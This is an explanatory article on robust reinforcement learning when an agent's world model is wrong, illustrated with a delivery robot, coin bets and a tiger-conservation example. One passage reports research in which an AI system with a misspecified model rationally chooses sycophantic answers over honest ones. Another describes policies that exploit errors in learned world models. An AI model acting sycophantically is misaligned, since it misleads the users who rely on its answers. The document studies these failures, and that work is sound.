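# Robust reinforcement learning when the agent's world model is wrong

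## What does it mean for an agent's world model to be wrong?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or trading software, makes a series of decisions and learns from the rewards that follow. Many agents plan with a world model, a description of what each action is likely to lead to, which they usually learn from data. A world model is always simpler than the world, so some of its predictions are wrong. Robust reinforcement learning studies how an agent can stay reliable despite these errors.

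### The agent, its model and its plan

The standard form of world model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Consider a robot that carries parcels from a depot on the ground floor to an office upstairs. An MDP for this task consists of:

- states: the robot is at the depot, at one of two points on a ramp, or has delivered the parcel
- actions: at the depot, the robot can wait for the lift or set off up the ramp
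- transition probabilities: each wait succeeds with probability p, and the robot then rides up and delivers within the same step. A failed wait leaves it at the depot. The ramp never fails but takes three steps
- rewards: 1 in the step that completes the delivery, and 0 otherwise.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In this model, a robot that has waited in vain ten times is in the same state as one that has just arrived.

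A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value is the expected sum of the rewards it earns, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Discounting favours early rewards and keeps the total finite. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards between 0 and 1, so no policy has a value above 1/(1 − γ).

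Take γ = 0.9. The ramp is worth 0.9² = 0.81, because its reward comes in the third step. The policy of always waiting for the lift has a value V that satisfies

V = p + (1 − p) × 0.9 × V, which gives V = p / (0.1 + 0.9p).

Waiting is worth 0.909 if p is 0.5, which beats the ramp, but only 0.714 if p is 0.2, in which case the robot should take the ramp. The two policies have equal value at p ≈ 0.299.

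A model-based agent estimates the transition probabilities from data, then computes the best policy as though the estimate were exact, often using value iteration. It starts with a guess at the value of each action in each state, and repeatedly replaces that guess with the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the best action in the next state. Chen and colleagues show that each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. For the robot with p = 0.5 and an initial guess of zero, the successive values of waiting are 0.5, 0.725, 0.826 and 0.872, approaching 0.909. This convergence does not depend on p being correct.

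Model-free agents learn values or policies directly, without explicitly representing transition probabilities. This does not remove the problem, because a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025) implies that training an agent to generalise across a wide range of tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate world model.

A Bayesian agent considers several candidate environments. Its prior gives each one a probability before any data arrive, and Bayes' rule uses the data to update the prior to a posterior. Suppose the robot gives equal prior weight to a good lift (p = 0.5) and a bad one (p = 0.2). One failed wait raises the probability of the bad lift to 0.62, and three in a row raise it to 0.80. The primer *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* defines the Bayes-optimal policy as the one that does best on average over the prior.

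### Four kinds of model error

The simplest error is a misestimated probability. Suppose the true p is 0.2 and the robot estimates it from ten waits. About 32% of the time, it will see three or more successes and wrongly prefer the lift. More data of the same kind is enough to fix this, and after 1,000 waits the robot will almost never make this mistake.

A gap between training and deployment is harder to deal with. Developers often train an agent in a simulator and then deploy it in the real environment. In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a policy's gap as its score in simulation minus its score on the same measure in the real environment. They trace the gap to differences in what the agent observes, what its actions do, how states follow one another and what earns reward. If the simulated lift has p = 0.5 and the real one has p =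 0.2, the gap for the waiting policy is 0.909 − 0.714, or about 0.2.

The same thing happens to software agents built on language models. Liu and colleagues studied tool calling, in which a model fills in the parameters of a program on a user's behalf. When the instructions changed from English to Chinese, the error rate of GPT-5, a model since superseded, rose from 13.5% to 28.5%. Models often understood the request and picked the right tool, but then copied Chinese words into fields that accept only English.

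According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a policy learned in a nominal environment (the designer's single best estimate) might fail catastrophically after small changes to the task. Running the simulator more does not fix this, because it only improves the estimate of the simulator. Data from the real building would help if the robot can collect it safely.

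A model can also lack a state variable. Suppose the lift works on half of all days and is out of order all day on the other half. A robot that records its first wait each morning correctly finds that half of them succeed. Its model has no state for "out of order", so it treats every wait as having an independent 50% chance of success and values waiting at 0.909. The true value is 0.5, because the robot waits forever when the lift is out of order. The best plan, which no policy defined on the model's own states can express, is to wait once and then take the ramp. This plan is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.86.

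More first-morning records would only confirm the figure of one half, so the robot needs a richer model. Simulators often supply the full state, while real sensors leave part of it out, and *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) lists this mismatch among the standard causes of failure after training. The problem is then a partially observable MDP, in which the agent must act on incomplete evidence about the state.

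Finally, other agents may react to the policy. Suppose p is 0.5 while the robot uses the lift only occasionally. Once it always waits for the lift, the office staff learn that it gives way and step in ahead of it, so p falls to 0.2. The robot re-estimates p and switches to the ramp. The staff forget that it gives way, its occasional trips by lift go well again, and the robot re-estimates p and returns to the lift. Each estimate was accurate for the policy that produced the data.

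Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the example of human drivers who anticipate the driving style of an autonomous vehicle. They separate such cases from ordinary learning problems because the environment responds to the policy itself as well as to the actions taken. A better estimate of p would not solve this, because there is no single p to estimate. A model of how people respond might, if their responses were stable enough to learn. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, doubt that they are. In their example of a household robot, fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but only a set of probability distributions can describe the people around it.

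### Realizability

The robot considers every MDP with p between 0 and 1, so the true MDP is still among its models when it only misestimates p. Theorists call this realizability. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that, for a Bayesian agent, it means the prior gives the true environment nonzero probability. Much of the theory depends on realizability. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the universal assumption behind one large family of results, where it mainly stops errors from growing over a sequence of decisions.

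If realizability fails, the agent's models are misspecified. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) defines this strictly: the true process lies outside the closure of the agent's model class, so the agent's models cannot come arbitrarily close to it. Some writers use the word more loosely to include a prior that gives the truth the wrong weight. The Bayesian robot whose only candidates for p are 0.5 and 0.2 is misspecified in the strict sense if p is really 0.35. Its designers can fix that by adding candidates, but an agent in the physical world has no such easy repair.

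One reason an agent's world model can be wrong is the size of the world. A building with 300 doors, lights and switches, each with two settings, has 2^300 possible states, or about 10^90. Compact models avoid listing them all, but Appel and Kosoy argue that any family of models that includes an exact description of physical law would still be intractably large, because the physical world involves far more computation than the agent can perform.

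The agent is also part of the world it models. A complete model of the building would have to include the robot's own computer, and therefore the model itself. Demski and Garrabrant put it this way: "An agent can't fit inside its own head." A larger computer does not help. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as a program running inside its environment and proves that, whatever its capacity, such an agent faces a partially observable MDP with infinitely many states.

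The assumption is even harder to satisfy when the environment contains other learners. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may itself lie outside H. In that case, if Alice's strategy is in H, Bob's must be outside it, so at least one of them is learning about a strategy that their hypotheses exclude. Finding a natural class that avoids this is called the grain of truth problem. According to Demski and Garrabrant, a construction called reflective oracles solves it very generally, but requires unlimited computing power. Kosoy and Pathak still consider the problem open.

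A small agent could still know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions, but be unable to compute what follows from them. Demski and Garrabrant grant that such an agent would, in a sense, contain the right model. Also, not everyone expects the mismatch in size to be decisive. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the "big world hypothesis", that the agent is often orders of magnitude smaller than its environment, with the hypothesis that large neural networks are converging on a shared picture of reality. If the second is right, an agent trained in a learned simulator might transfer to the real world without further work. Neither point gives today's agents an exactly true hypothesis that they can compute with.

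### Uncertainty without probabilities

An agent that cannot list the true environment may still know something about it. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, some red and the rest black. If the agent knows that exactly 25 are red, it faces risk, because it knows the odds but cannot foresee the draw. *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (Knight, 1921) contrasts risk with true uncertainty, now called Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities cannot be measured. The agent faces Knightian uncertainty if it knows only that at most 25 balls are red and has no idea how the urn was filled.

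A Bayesian would still choose a prior. For example, if every number of red balls from 0 to 25 is equally likely, the chance of red is 0.125. The alternative is to keep every distribution that fits the evidence, which here means every one with P(red) from 0 to 0.25. These distributions form a credal set, which is a nonempty, closed and convex set of distributions. It is closed because it includes its endpoints, and convex because any mixture of two members is also a member. Convexity is reasonable here because if the agent cannot rule out an urn with no red balls or an urn with 25, it cannot rule out that someone tossed a coin to choose between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a credal set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion.

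The worst-case expectation of a payoff f over a credal set Ψ is the lowest expectation that any member gives it:

E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f].

Suppose a ticket costs 1 and pays 10 if the ball is red. The probability of red, a, is between 0 and 0.25, so the expected profit, 10a − 1, is between −1 and 1.5. A Bayesian agent with a = 0.125 expects to gain 0.25 and buys the ticket. An agent that goes by the worst case declines, because at a = 0 the expected loss is 1. Another ticket costs 1 and pays 1.5 if the ball is black, for an expected profit of 0.5 − 1.5a. The worst-case agent buys this one, because even at a = 0.25 the expected profit is 0.125. It evaluates the two tickets at different values of a, so it isn't using a single pessimistic estimate.

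Under the maximin rule, an agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward (the rule is called minimax when the problem is stated in losses). If the delivery robot knows only that p lies between 0.2 and 0.5, waiting has a worst-case value of 0.714 and the ramp is worth 0.81 for certain, so the robot takes the ramp. Kosoy and Pathak note that the rule follows from natural axioms about preferences. Its drawback, as the red ticket illustrates, is that the agent turns down bets that would be good under most of the distributions it considers possible.

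### Regret and its benchmarks

Researchers usually judge a learning agent by its regret, the reward it forgoes compared with some benchmark. Different literatures use different benchmarks, often under the same name. Suppose the robot knows that p lies between 0.2 and 0.5, the true p is 0.5, and it takes the ramp on a morning when the lift would have come at once.

| Benchmark | Benchmark value | Regret of taking the ramp |
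|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the true environment (standard reinforcement learning) | 0.909 | 0.099 |
| Best fixed action in hindsight (adversarial learning) | 1 | 0.19 |
| Maximin value of the true hypothesis (robust bandits, infra-Bayesianism) | 0.81 | 0 |

A robot that waited for the lift would have an expected regret of −0.099 against the maximin value, because conditions in the building were better than the worst case. Appel and Kosoy chose this benchmark because, for some problems with an adversarial environment, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the task. The maximin benchmark avoids that result but is easier to meet, so two regret bounds with the same formula can guarantee quite different performance if they use different benchmarks.

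Two traditions plan for the worst case. The older one comes from robust control and operations research. Its central object is the robust MDP, whose transition probabilities may lie anywhere in a given set. Aryal and colleagues trace the robust MDP to 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. The other tradition is infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed from 2020 within AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. It starts from the failure of realizability and uses hypotheses that describe the world only in part.

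## What happens when an agent trusts a wrong model?

An agent that plans as though its model were exact can do far worse than the size of the model's errors suggests, and both traditions respond to this problem.

### How small errors grow

The simulation lemma limits how far a policy's value in the model can be from its value in the true environment. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model gets them right, but its transition probabilities are off by up to e in total variation. This means that, for any state and action, the model puts at most a share e of the probability on the wrong next states. The lemma then says that

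|value in the model − true value| ≤ γe / (1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.99, a policy can be worth at most 100. If e is 0.01, the bound on the error in value is 99, so a model that is 99% right about every step guarantees almost nothing about a long task. At γ = 0.9, the maximum value is 10, and the same model can be off by at most 0.9.

The classical bound is too pessimistic for long tasks, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed. Its proof adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so after 100 steps it treats all of the probability as misplaced, and it still keeps adding. Lobel and Parr instead track the share on which the model and the environment agree. This is at least (1 − e)^t after t steps, or 37% after 100 steps. Their bound is

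1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)),

which comes to 49.7 in the same example. No better bound is possible. Take a machine that earns 1 per step and that, according to the model, runs forever. Its predicted value is 100. If it really has a 1% chance of breaking down for good at each step, its true value is 50.3.

An error in value harms the agent only if it leads to a worse policy. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the model falls short of the true best policy by at most twice the value error. The loss is often smaller. For example, the delivery robot that trusts a simulated p of 0.5 when the real p is 0.2 overestimates the value of waiting by about 0.2, but it loses only 0.096 by not taking the ramp.

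### Why planning favours flattering errors

When an agent plans, its overestimates and underestimates of value don't cancel out, because it selects the policy with the highest estimated value, and a policy can get a high estimate either by being good or by being overestimated.

After ten trials of one bad lift (p = 0.2), the delivery robot had a 32% chance of wrongly preferring it to the ramp. If the building has ten such lifts and the robot tries each ten times, there is a 98% chance that at least one looks better than the ramp. The robot will then wait for whichever lift had the luckiest record, although none of its ten estimates was biased.

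*RENEW* (2026) describes how a policy trained inside a learned world model can find transitions that the model misestimates and use them to earn high returns that do not carry over to the true environment. Researchers call this model exploitation.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two transition models as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper proves that this is nearly unavoidable when the agent can choose among all randomised policies. The only exceptions are models that rank every pair of policies identically, or that give every policy the same value. This is because, unless the two models agree everywhere on which small changes to a policy are improvements, some change raises the value in one model and lowers it in the other. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not prevent this.

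Some of these reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also works out how far ahead an agent can safely plan. If the designer can tolerate reversals of up to m, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) must be no longer than

H = [(1 + m) + √((1 − m)² + 4m/e)] / 2.

With a model error of e = 0.01 and m = 1, H is 11, so the discount factor γ can be at most about 0.91. At γ = 0.99, the same model error allows reversals of up to 49.7.

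These are worst cases, and practical systems can do better. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tests a method that plans a few steps ahead in a learned model, acts, and plans again. On a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, predicted returns differed little from actual returns across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that the short horizon and constant replanning probably explain this, but cautions that models of other environments may be less accurate.

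### What a Bayesian agent learns from the wrong hypotheses

More data does not always fix a wrong model. If a Bayesian agent's hypotheses include the true environment, its predictions converge to the truth for the policy it follows. Otherwise, the agent can only find the wrong hypothesis that is best in a particular sense.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution p to a model q is

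D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much worse a model q predicts the data than the true distribution p does, on average per observation. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that, for a random sample and under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates near the models with the smallest divergence. The result goes back to *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966), which also shows that the posterior need not settle on one model. Suppose a coin is fair but the agent considers only a 40% or a 60% chance of heads. Both models are equally close to the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% model by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the agent drifts back and forth between being nearly certain of one model and nearly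 certain of the other.

Even when the posterior settles, the closest model can lead the agent to choose badly. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives an example in which an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet wins 1, a wrong one loses 1 and staying out pays 0. The true chance of heads is 0.6, but the agent considers only two values, 0.9 and 0.4, and initially thinks them equally likely.

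| Model | KL divergence from the truth | Best bet according to the model | True payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 0.9 | 0.311 | Heads | 0.2 |
| Heads 0.4 | 0.081 | Tails | −0.2 |

After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are about ten billion to one in favour of the 0.4 model. The agent therefore bets on tails and loses 0.2 a round on average, when it could have stayed out and lost nothing. The other model fits the tosses worse, but it would have led the agent to the better bet, which was heads.

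The convergence theorem also assumes a random sample, and the world does not always supply one. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* considers an agent that believes it is watching independent tosses of a coin and initially treats every bias as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. If heads and tails simply alternate, the prediction approaches 1/2, which is at least a reasonable summary. But suppose the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on:

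| Run just finished | Heads so far | Tosses so far | Predicted chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 tails | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 4 heads | 5 | 7 | 0.67 |
| 8 tails | 5 | 15 | 0.35 |
| 16 heads | 21 | 31 | 0.67 |
| 32 tails | 21 | 63 | 0.34 |

The agent's prediction swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. At the end of each run, the agent favours the outcome that is about to stop appearing, and it keeps favouring it for roughly the first third of the next run. These periods of error double in length with each run. A very short program could generate the whole sequence, but the agent has no hypothesis in which one toss depends on another.

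### When the agent's actions shape its data

The bets in these examples do not affect the coin. In reinforcement learning, the policy affects which data the agent sees, so the closest model depends on the policy, while the policy depends on the model. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe the points at which this loop can come to rest. For a single agent, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is a strategy for which there is a belief such that:

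- the strategy is optimal given the belief
- the belief puts all its weight on the models that are closest, in KL divergence, to the data that the strategy generates.

If the agent's behaviour converges, it provably converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but it may not converge. For the delivery robot whose colleagues learn to step in ahead of it, neither always waiting for the lift nor always taking the ramp is an equilibrium, because each policy produces data that make the other look better.

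Behaviour can also settle on the wrong choice, as an example about taxation shows. In a version with figures from Lanzani, a worker can earn 1 or 2, and earning 2 takes extra effort worth 0.4. The average tax rate is 25% on an income of 1 and 50% on an income of 2. Earning 1 is better because it leaves 0.75 after tax and effort, rather than 0.6. However, the worker wrongly assumes that the tax rate is the same at every income.

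| Current income | Tax rate the worker sees | Predicted payoff from earning 1 | Predicted payoff from earning 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The worker prefers to earn 2 in both cases, and so ends up earning 2. Further tax bills will not correct the mistake, since they match the 50% rate the worker already believes in. To discover the error, the worker would have to earn less for a while and then doubt that there is a single rate, instead of just revising the estimate of it.

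*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2015) extends the idea to MDPs whose true transition probabilities lie outside the agent's prior. *Epistemic Traps* applies it to AI systems that choose between honest and sycophantic answers. With a correct model, the system is honest whenever honesty has the higher expected utility. In the paper's misspecified case, honesty is guaranteed only if the true probability attached to honest answers is above one half and the one attached to sycophantic answers is below it. Otherwise, sycophancy can be a rational response to the system's beliefs even when honesty is the better policy.

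### An agent that doubts its models

Lanzani's remedy is an agent that checks how well its models explain the past, and becomes more cautious if they do so badly. For a given model q, the agent values an action at

min over p of { E_p[payoff] + D(p‖q)/λ }.

The agent then averages these values over its posterior. The minimum allows for outcomes worse than q predicts, but the second term makes large departures from q count for less. A larger λ makes the agent more cautious. Lanzani sets λ to the average log-likelihood ratio divided by a constant c. The ratio compares the agent's best model with the best-fitting distribution from a much wider set.

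In the coin example with c = 0.1, λ settles at about 0.81. 0.4 is still the agent's best model, but the value it assigns to a bet on tails falls from 0.2 to −0.19, so it declines the bet.

Lanzani wants an agent to be both safe and consistent. An agent is safe if its long-run average payoff is at least close to what it could guarantee against every possible outcome, and consistent if it does nearly as well as the best action when one of its models is correct or almost correct. When the same model fits best whatever the agent does, a suitable c gives both properties. An ordinary Bayesian agent is not safe, as the coin example shows, and an agent that always assumes the worst is not consistent. Rules that are much more lenient or much more demanding than Lanzani's lack one of these properties in some problems. A lenient misspecified agent reaches a Berk–Nash equilibrium if its behaviour settles,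 while one that is too demanding ends up following a maximin rule.

### A Dutch book against a Bayesian

The problem is harder when another agent can predict what the learner will do. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a game with two unrelated yes-or-no questions, A and B. The answer to each is yes with probability 1/2. Omega, who is good at predicting both the answers and the learner, chooses which question to ask. The learner can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1.

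Bob is a Bayesian with a single joint distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice, and he assumes that placing a bet does not change the answer. Whatever the distribution, once Omega asks a question, Bob must assign a probability of at least 1/2 to either yes or no. He therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 from one of the bets, so he always accepts.

Suppose Bob would answer yes to both questions. Both answers are right only a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, Omega can ask a question that Bob will get wrong. Bob's expected payoff per round is

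0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look acceptable but together lead to a sure loss. Here Bob loses only on average, but a loss becomes practically certain over many rounds. Changing his answers doesn't help, because Omega predicts the new ones too.

Ingrid instead has a credal set containing every joint distribution that Bob might have chosen. For any pair of answers she might plan to give, the set includes a distribution under which Omega picks out the mistakes, so her worst-case payoff is −0.475. Declining yields 0 under every distribution in the set, so she declines.

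The argument depends on Omega's ability to predict the bets. A player with a private coin could answer at random and be right half the time whichever question Omega asked, for an average gain of 0.05. A Bayesian like Bob could also avoid the losses by giving enough weight to the hypothesis that Omega predicts each reply and chooses the question accordingly. But Bob would then need to model a predictor that contains a model of him, and he cannot do this perfectly if Omega's model of him is perfect.

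### Why doing well on every hypothesis is not enough

An agent can have low regret against the best policy for each environment it considers and still not behave sensibly in other environments. Matolcsi gives an example in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*.

Suppose that a good action always has a loss of 0 and a bad action always has a loss of 1, whatever the agent observes. The agent's hypotheses are all bandits, meaning environments in which each observation depends only on the latest action. The agent takes the bad action as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0, and switches permanently to the good action the first time this pattern breaks.

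If the observations are fair coin tosses, the alternating pattern has an even chance of breaking at each step. The agent then takes the bad action twice on average, and the average is at most 2.2 for any bandit. With γ = 0.99, this is a small loss out of a possible 100, so the policy has low regret under every hypothesis. In an environment that always alternates between 0 and 1, the agent takes the bad action forever and loses the full 100.

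A larger hypothesis class would include the alternating sequence but leave out others. Matolcsi's next example is a sequence with a 1 at every position whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1) and a 0 elsewhere. No model with finitely many hidden states gives this sequence more than a vanishing probability, so the agent can again behave absurdly when it occurs. A simple rule generates the sequence, so it is not an arbitrary string that the agent would be unlucky to meet. Matolcsi concedes that the policy looks contrived and that ordinary training may never produce one like it, but the example shows that low regret alone cannot rule out such a policy. Hypotheses that are sets of distributions allow a similar failure.

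Requiring the agent to be Bayes-optimal prevents it from taking an action that is worse whatever happens, provided it knows that its actions never affect its observations and at least one of its hypotheses gives every finite sequence of observations a nonzero probability. This protection can disappear once the agent thinks its actions might affect what it observes. Matolcsi imagines observations that spell out a message in Morse code, promising a long period of reward if the agent keeps taking the bad action until a certain step. If the prior makes such messages likely only in worlds where the promise is true, the agent does so. The reward does not arrive, and a new message appears with an apology and another promise. With a suitably bad prior, the agent can spend most of its life taking the bad action.

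### Can a Bayesian learn half a pattern?

A less contrived prior may do better. Solomonoff induction is an idealised Bayesian predictor that no computer can run exactly. It considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. In some bit sequences, every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. No computable hypothesis describes the whole of such a sequence, so the usual guarantee does not apply, even though the pattern in the even-numbered bits is easy to spot.

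Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that Solomonoff induction also detects the pattern in the even bits, with its probability for the correct even bit approaching 1. The same is true of any deterministic pattern that a program can check. Because some programs stop producing output, the raw probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. The theorem holds if the predictor rescales them to add up to 1, but can fail if it does not.

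The 2011 proof relied on an unpublished result, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version of it. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) gives their own proof, which also shows how fast the errors shrink. The sum of the squared errors on the even bits is finite, but for some choices of the odd bits the sum of the errors is infinite. The predictor can therefore become ever more confident that the next even bit will fit the pattern, while its successive predictions still imply that the pattern will eventually break. For general patterns, the bound on the squared errors grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes the pattern, so it is weak for complicated patterns.

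Random patterns are harder, and nobody has proved that ordinary Solomonoff induction learns the 0.9 when each even bit is 0 with probability 0.9, independently of everything else. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves this for a version that uses reflective oracles, the idealised construction that also solves the grain of truth problem. That version can also learn computable rules that only restrict the chance of a 1 to some interval. Its predictions approach that interval, whatever process generates the bits within those limits.

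These results all concern prediction. An agent that also acts has to consider that its actions might bring large rewards later, as in the Morse code example. Matolcsi is unsure whether an agent that maximises reward using Solomonoff induction would always learn to take the good action.

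## How can an agent plan against a whole set of models?

An agent that doubts its model can apply the maximin rule to many models at once. A robust MDP replaces the single transition model of an ordinary MDP with an uncertainty set U, which contains every transition model the designer considers plausible. If R(π, P) is the expected discounted reward of policy π under model P, the agent looks for the policy that achieves

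max over π of min over P in U of R(π, P).

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) dates the idea to 1973, although research began to grow quickly only in the mid-2000s. Infra-Bayesian writers call nearly the same object a supra-MDP.

The set might contain every model whose probabilities fall within confidence intervals around the estimates. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true model, there is at least a 95% chance that the policy will do at least as well in reality as its computed worst case. The guarantee does not apply if the true model is outside the set.

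### The robust Bellman equation

A set with even one uncertain probability usually contains infinitely many models, so the agent cannot try them all. Dynamic programming avoids the need to, because it finds the best action in each state from the values of the states that may come next. In an ordinary MDP, the optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ E_P V(s′)],

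where s′ is the next state.

Now suppose that each state and action has its own set U(s, a) of possible next-state distributions, and that every combination of members from these sets is a possible model. What happens in one state then places no limit on what can happen in another. Let V(s′) be the most that the agent can guarantee itself from s′ onwards. The worst that can follow action a in state s is that the next state comes from the distribution in U(s, a) with the lowest expected V, and that things continue to go as badly as possible from there. The agent takes the action for which this worst case is best:

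V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ min over P in U(s, a) of E_P V(s′)].

This is the robust Bellman equation. If the reward depends on the next state, as it does for the delivery robot, the reward term moves inside the minimum, because the choice of distribution then affects the reward too.

Value iteration still works because the right-hand side is a contraction, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses, V and W, differ by at most d in every state. Their expected values under any one distribution then also differ by at most d. Under the distribution in U(s, a) that is worst for W, V's expected value is at most d above W's minimum, so V's minimum is too. The same argument works with V and W exchanged, so the two minima differ by at most d. Choosing the best action cannot widen this gap, and discounting multiplies it by γ. Repeated rounds therefore converge to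 the same solution from any starting guess.

Robust value iteration runs as follows:

1. Start with any guess, such as a value of 0 in every state.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in U(s, a) with the lowest expected value under the current guess.
3. Multiply that expected value by γ and add the immediate reward. The highest result over the actions is the state's new value.
4. Stop when no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ) in a round, and in each state choose the action that came out best.

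The final values are then within ε of the correct ones. When γ is 0.9, ε is 0.01 and no value changes by more than 1 in the first round, Grand-Clément's bound limits the number of rounds to 70. The resulting policy's worst-case value is at most 0.18 below the best possible.

Only step 2 is new compared with ordinary value iteration, and it often takes little computation. For instance, if each probability has a lower and an upper limit, the agent can set every probability to its lower limit and then give the remaining probability to the least valuable next states first.

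### A worked example: protecting tigers

Suppose conservationists are protecting the tigers in a nature reserve, and each year they either run an anti-poaching programme or do nothing. With the programme, the tigers have a 6% risk of dying out that year. Without it, the risk depends on how easily tigers can move between different parts of the reserve. This is hard to measure, so the conservationists know only that the risk is between 8% and 20%. The programme costs 0.35 a year, and every year after extinction counts as a loss of 1. All of these figures are invented.

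Because the example uses losses, the planner minimises and the worst case is a maximum. With γ = 0.9, the total loss after extinction is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the conservationists run the programme every year until the tigers die out, their expected loss L satisfies

L = 0.35 + 0.9 × (0.06 × 10 + 0.94 × L), which gives L = 0.89/0.154 = 5.78.

If they do nothing and the yearly risk is p, the expected loss is 9p/(0.1 + 0.9p).

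| Policy | Yearly extinction risk | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Manage | 6% | 5.78 |
| Do nothing, lowest risk | 8% | 4.19 |
| Do nothing, midpoint risk | 14% | 5.58 |
| Do nothing, highest risk | 20% | 6.43 |

A planner who uses the midpoint as the nominal model does nothing, because 5.58 is less than 5.78. A robust planner compares 5.78 with 6.43 and runs the programme.

Robust value iteration reaches the same answer, but only after several rounds:

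| Round | Loss if extinct | Loss if managing this year | Worst-case loss if doing nothing this year | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.40 | 0.18 | Do nothing |
| 3 | 2.71 | 0.60 | 0.47 | Do nothing |
| 4 | 3.44 | 0.90 | 0.83 | Do nothing |
| 5 | 4.10 | 1.24 | 1.21 | Do nothing |
| 6 | 4.69 | 1.60 | 1.61 | Manage |
| Limit | 10 | 5.78 | 5.96 | Manage |

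Since the starting guess was zero, round n gives the losses over the next n years. A planner who looked only five years ahead would do nothing even in the worst case, because the losses from extinction over those years would not exceed the cost of the programme.

The robust decision depends only on the upper limit of the risk range. The two policies break even at a risk of 15.2%, so if the conservationists had put the upper limit at 15%, they would have done nothing. If the true risk is 8%, the robust choice of running the programme costs 1.59 more than doing nothing.

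### Which combinations of errors are possible?

The tiger problem has only one uncertain number. When there are several, the designer must also decide which combinations of values are possible. The derivation of the robust Bellman equation relied on the assumption that the worst case can be chosen separately for every state and action, a condition called state-action rectangularity. Under this condition, the agent has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, meaning that the agent always takes the same action in a given state.

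State-action rectangularity can make the agent too pessimistic. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two doors. One leads to a room with a reward of 1 and the other to an empty room, and from either room the agent returns to the start. The agent knows that exactly one door is good, but not which. A state-action rectangular set cannot represent this knowledge, because if it allows either door to be bad, it must also allow both to be bad. No policy can then guarantee more than 0.

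The weaker condition of state rectangularity allows links between the actions in a single state, but not between different states. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, associate it with work by Le Tallec and by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013). In the example, let p be the probability that the left door leads to the reward, and 1 − p the probability that the right door does. An agent that always goes left gets nothing if p is 0, and one that always goes right gets nothing if p is 1. But an agent that tosses a fair coin finds the reward with probability

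0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. At γ = 0.9 this policy is worth 0.5 × 0.9/(1 − 0.81) = 2.37.

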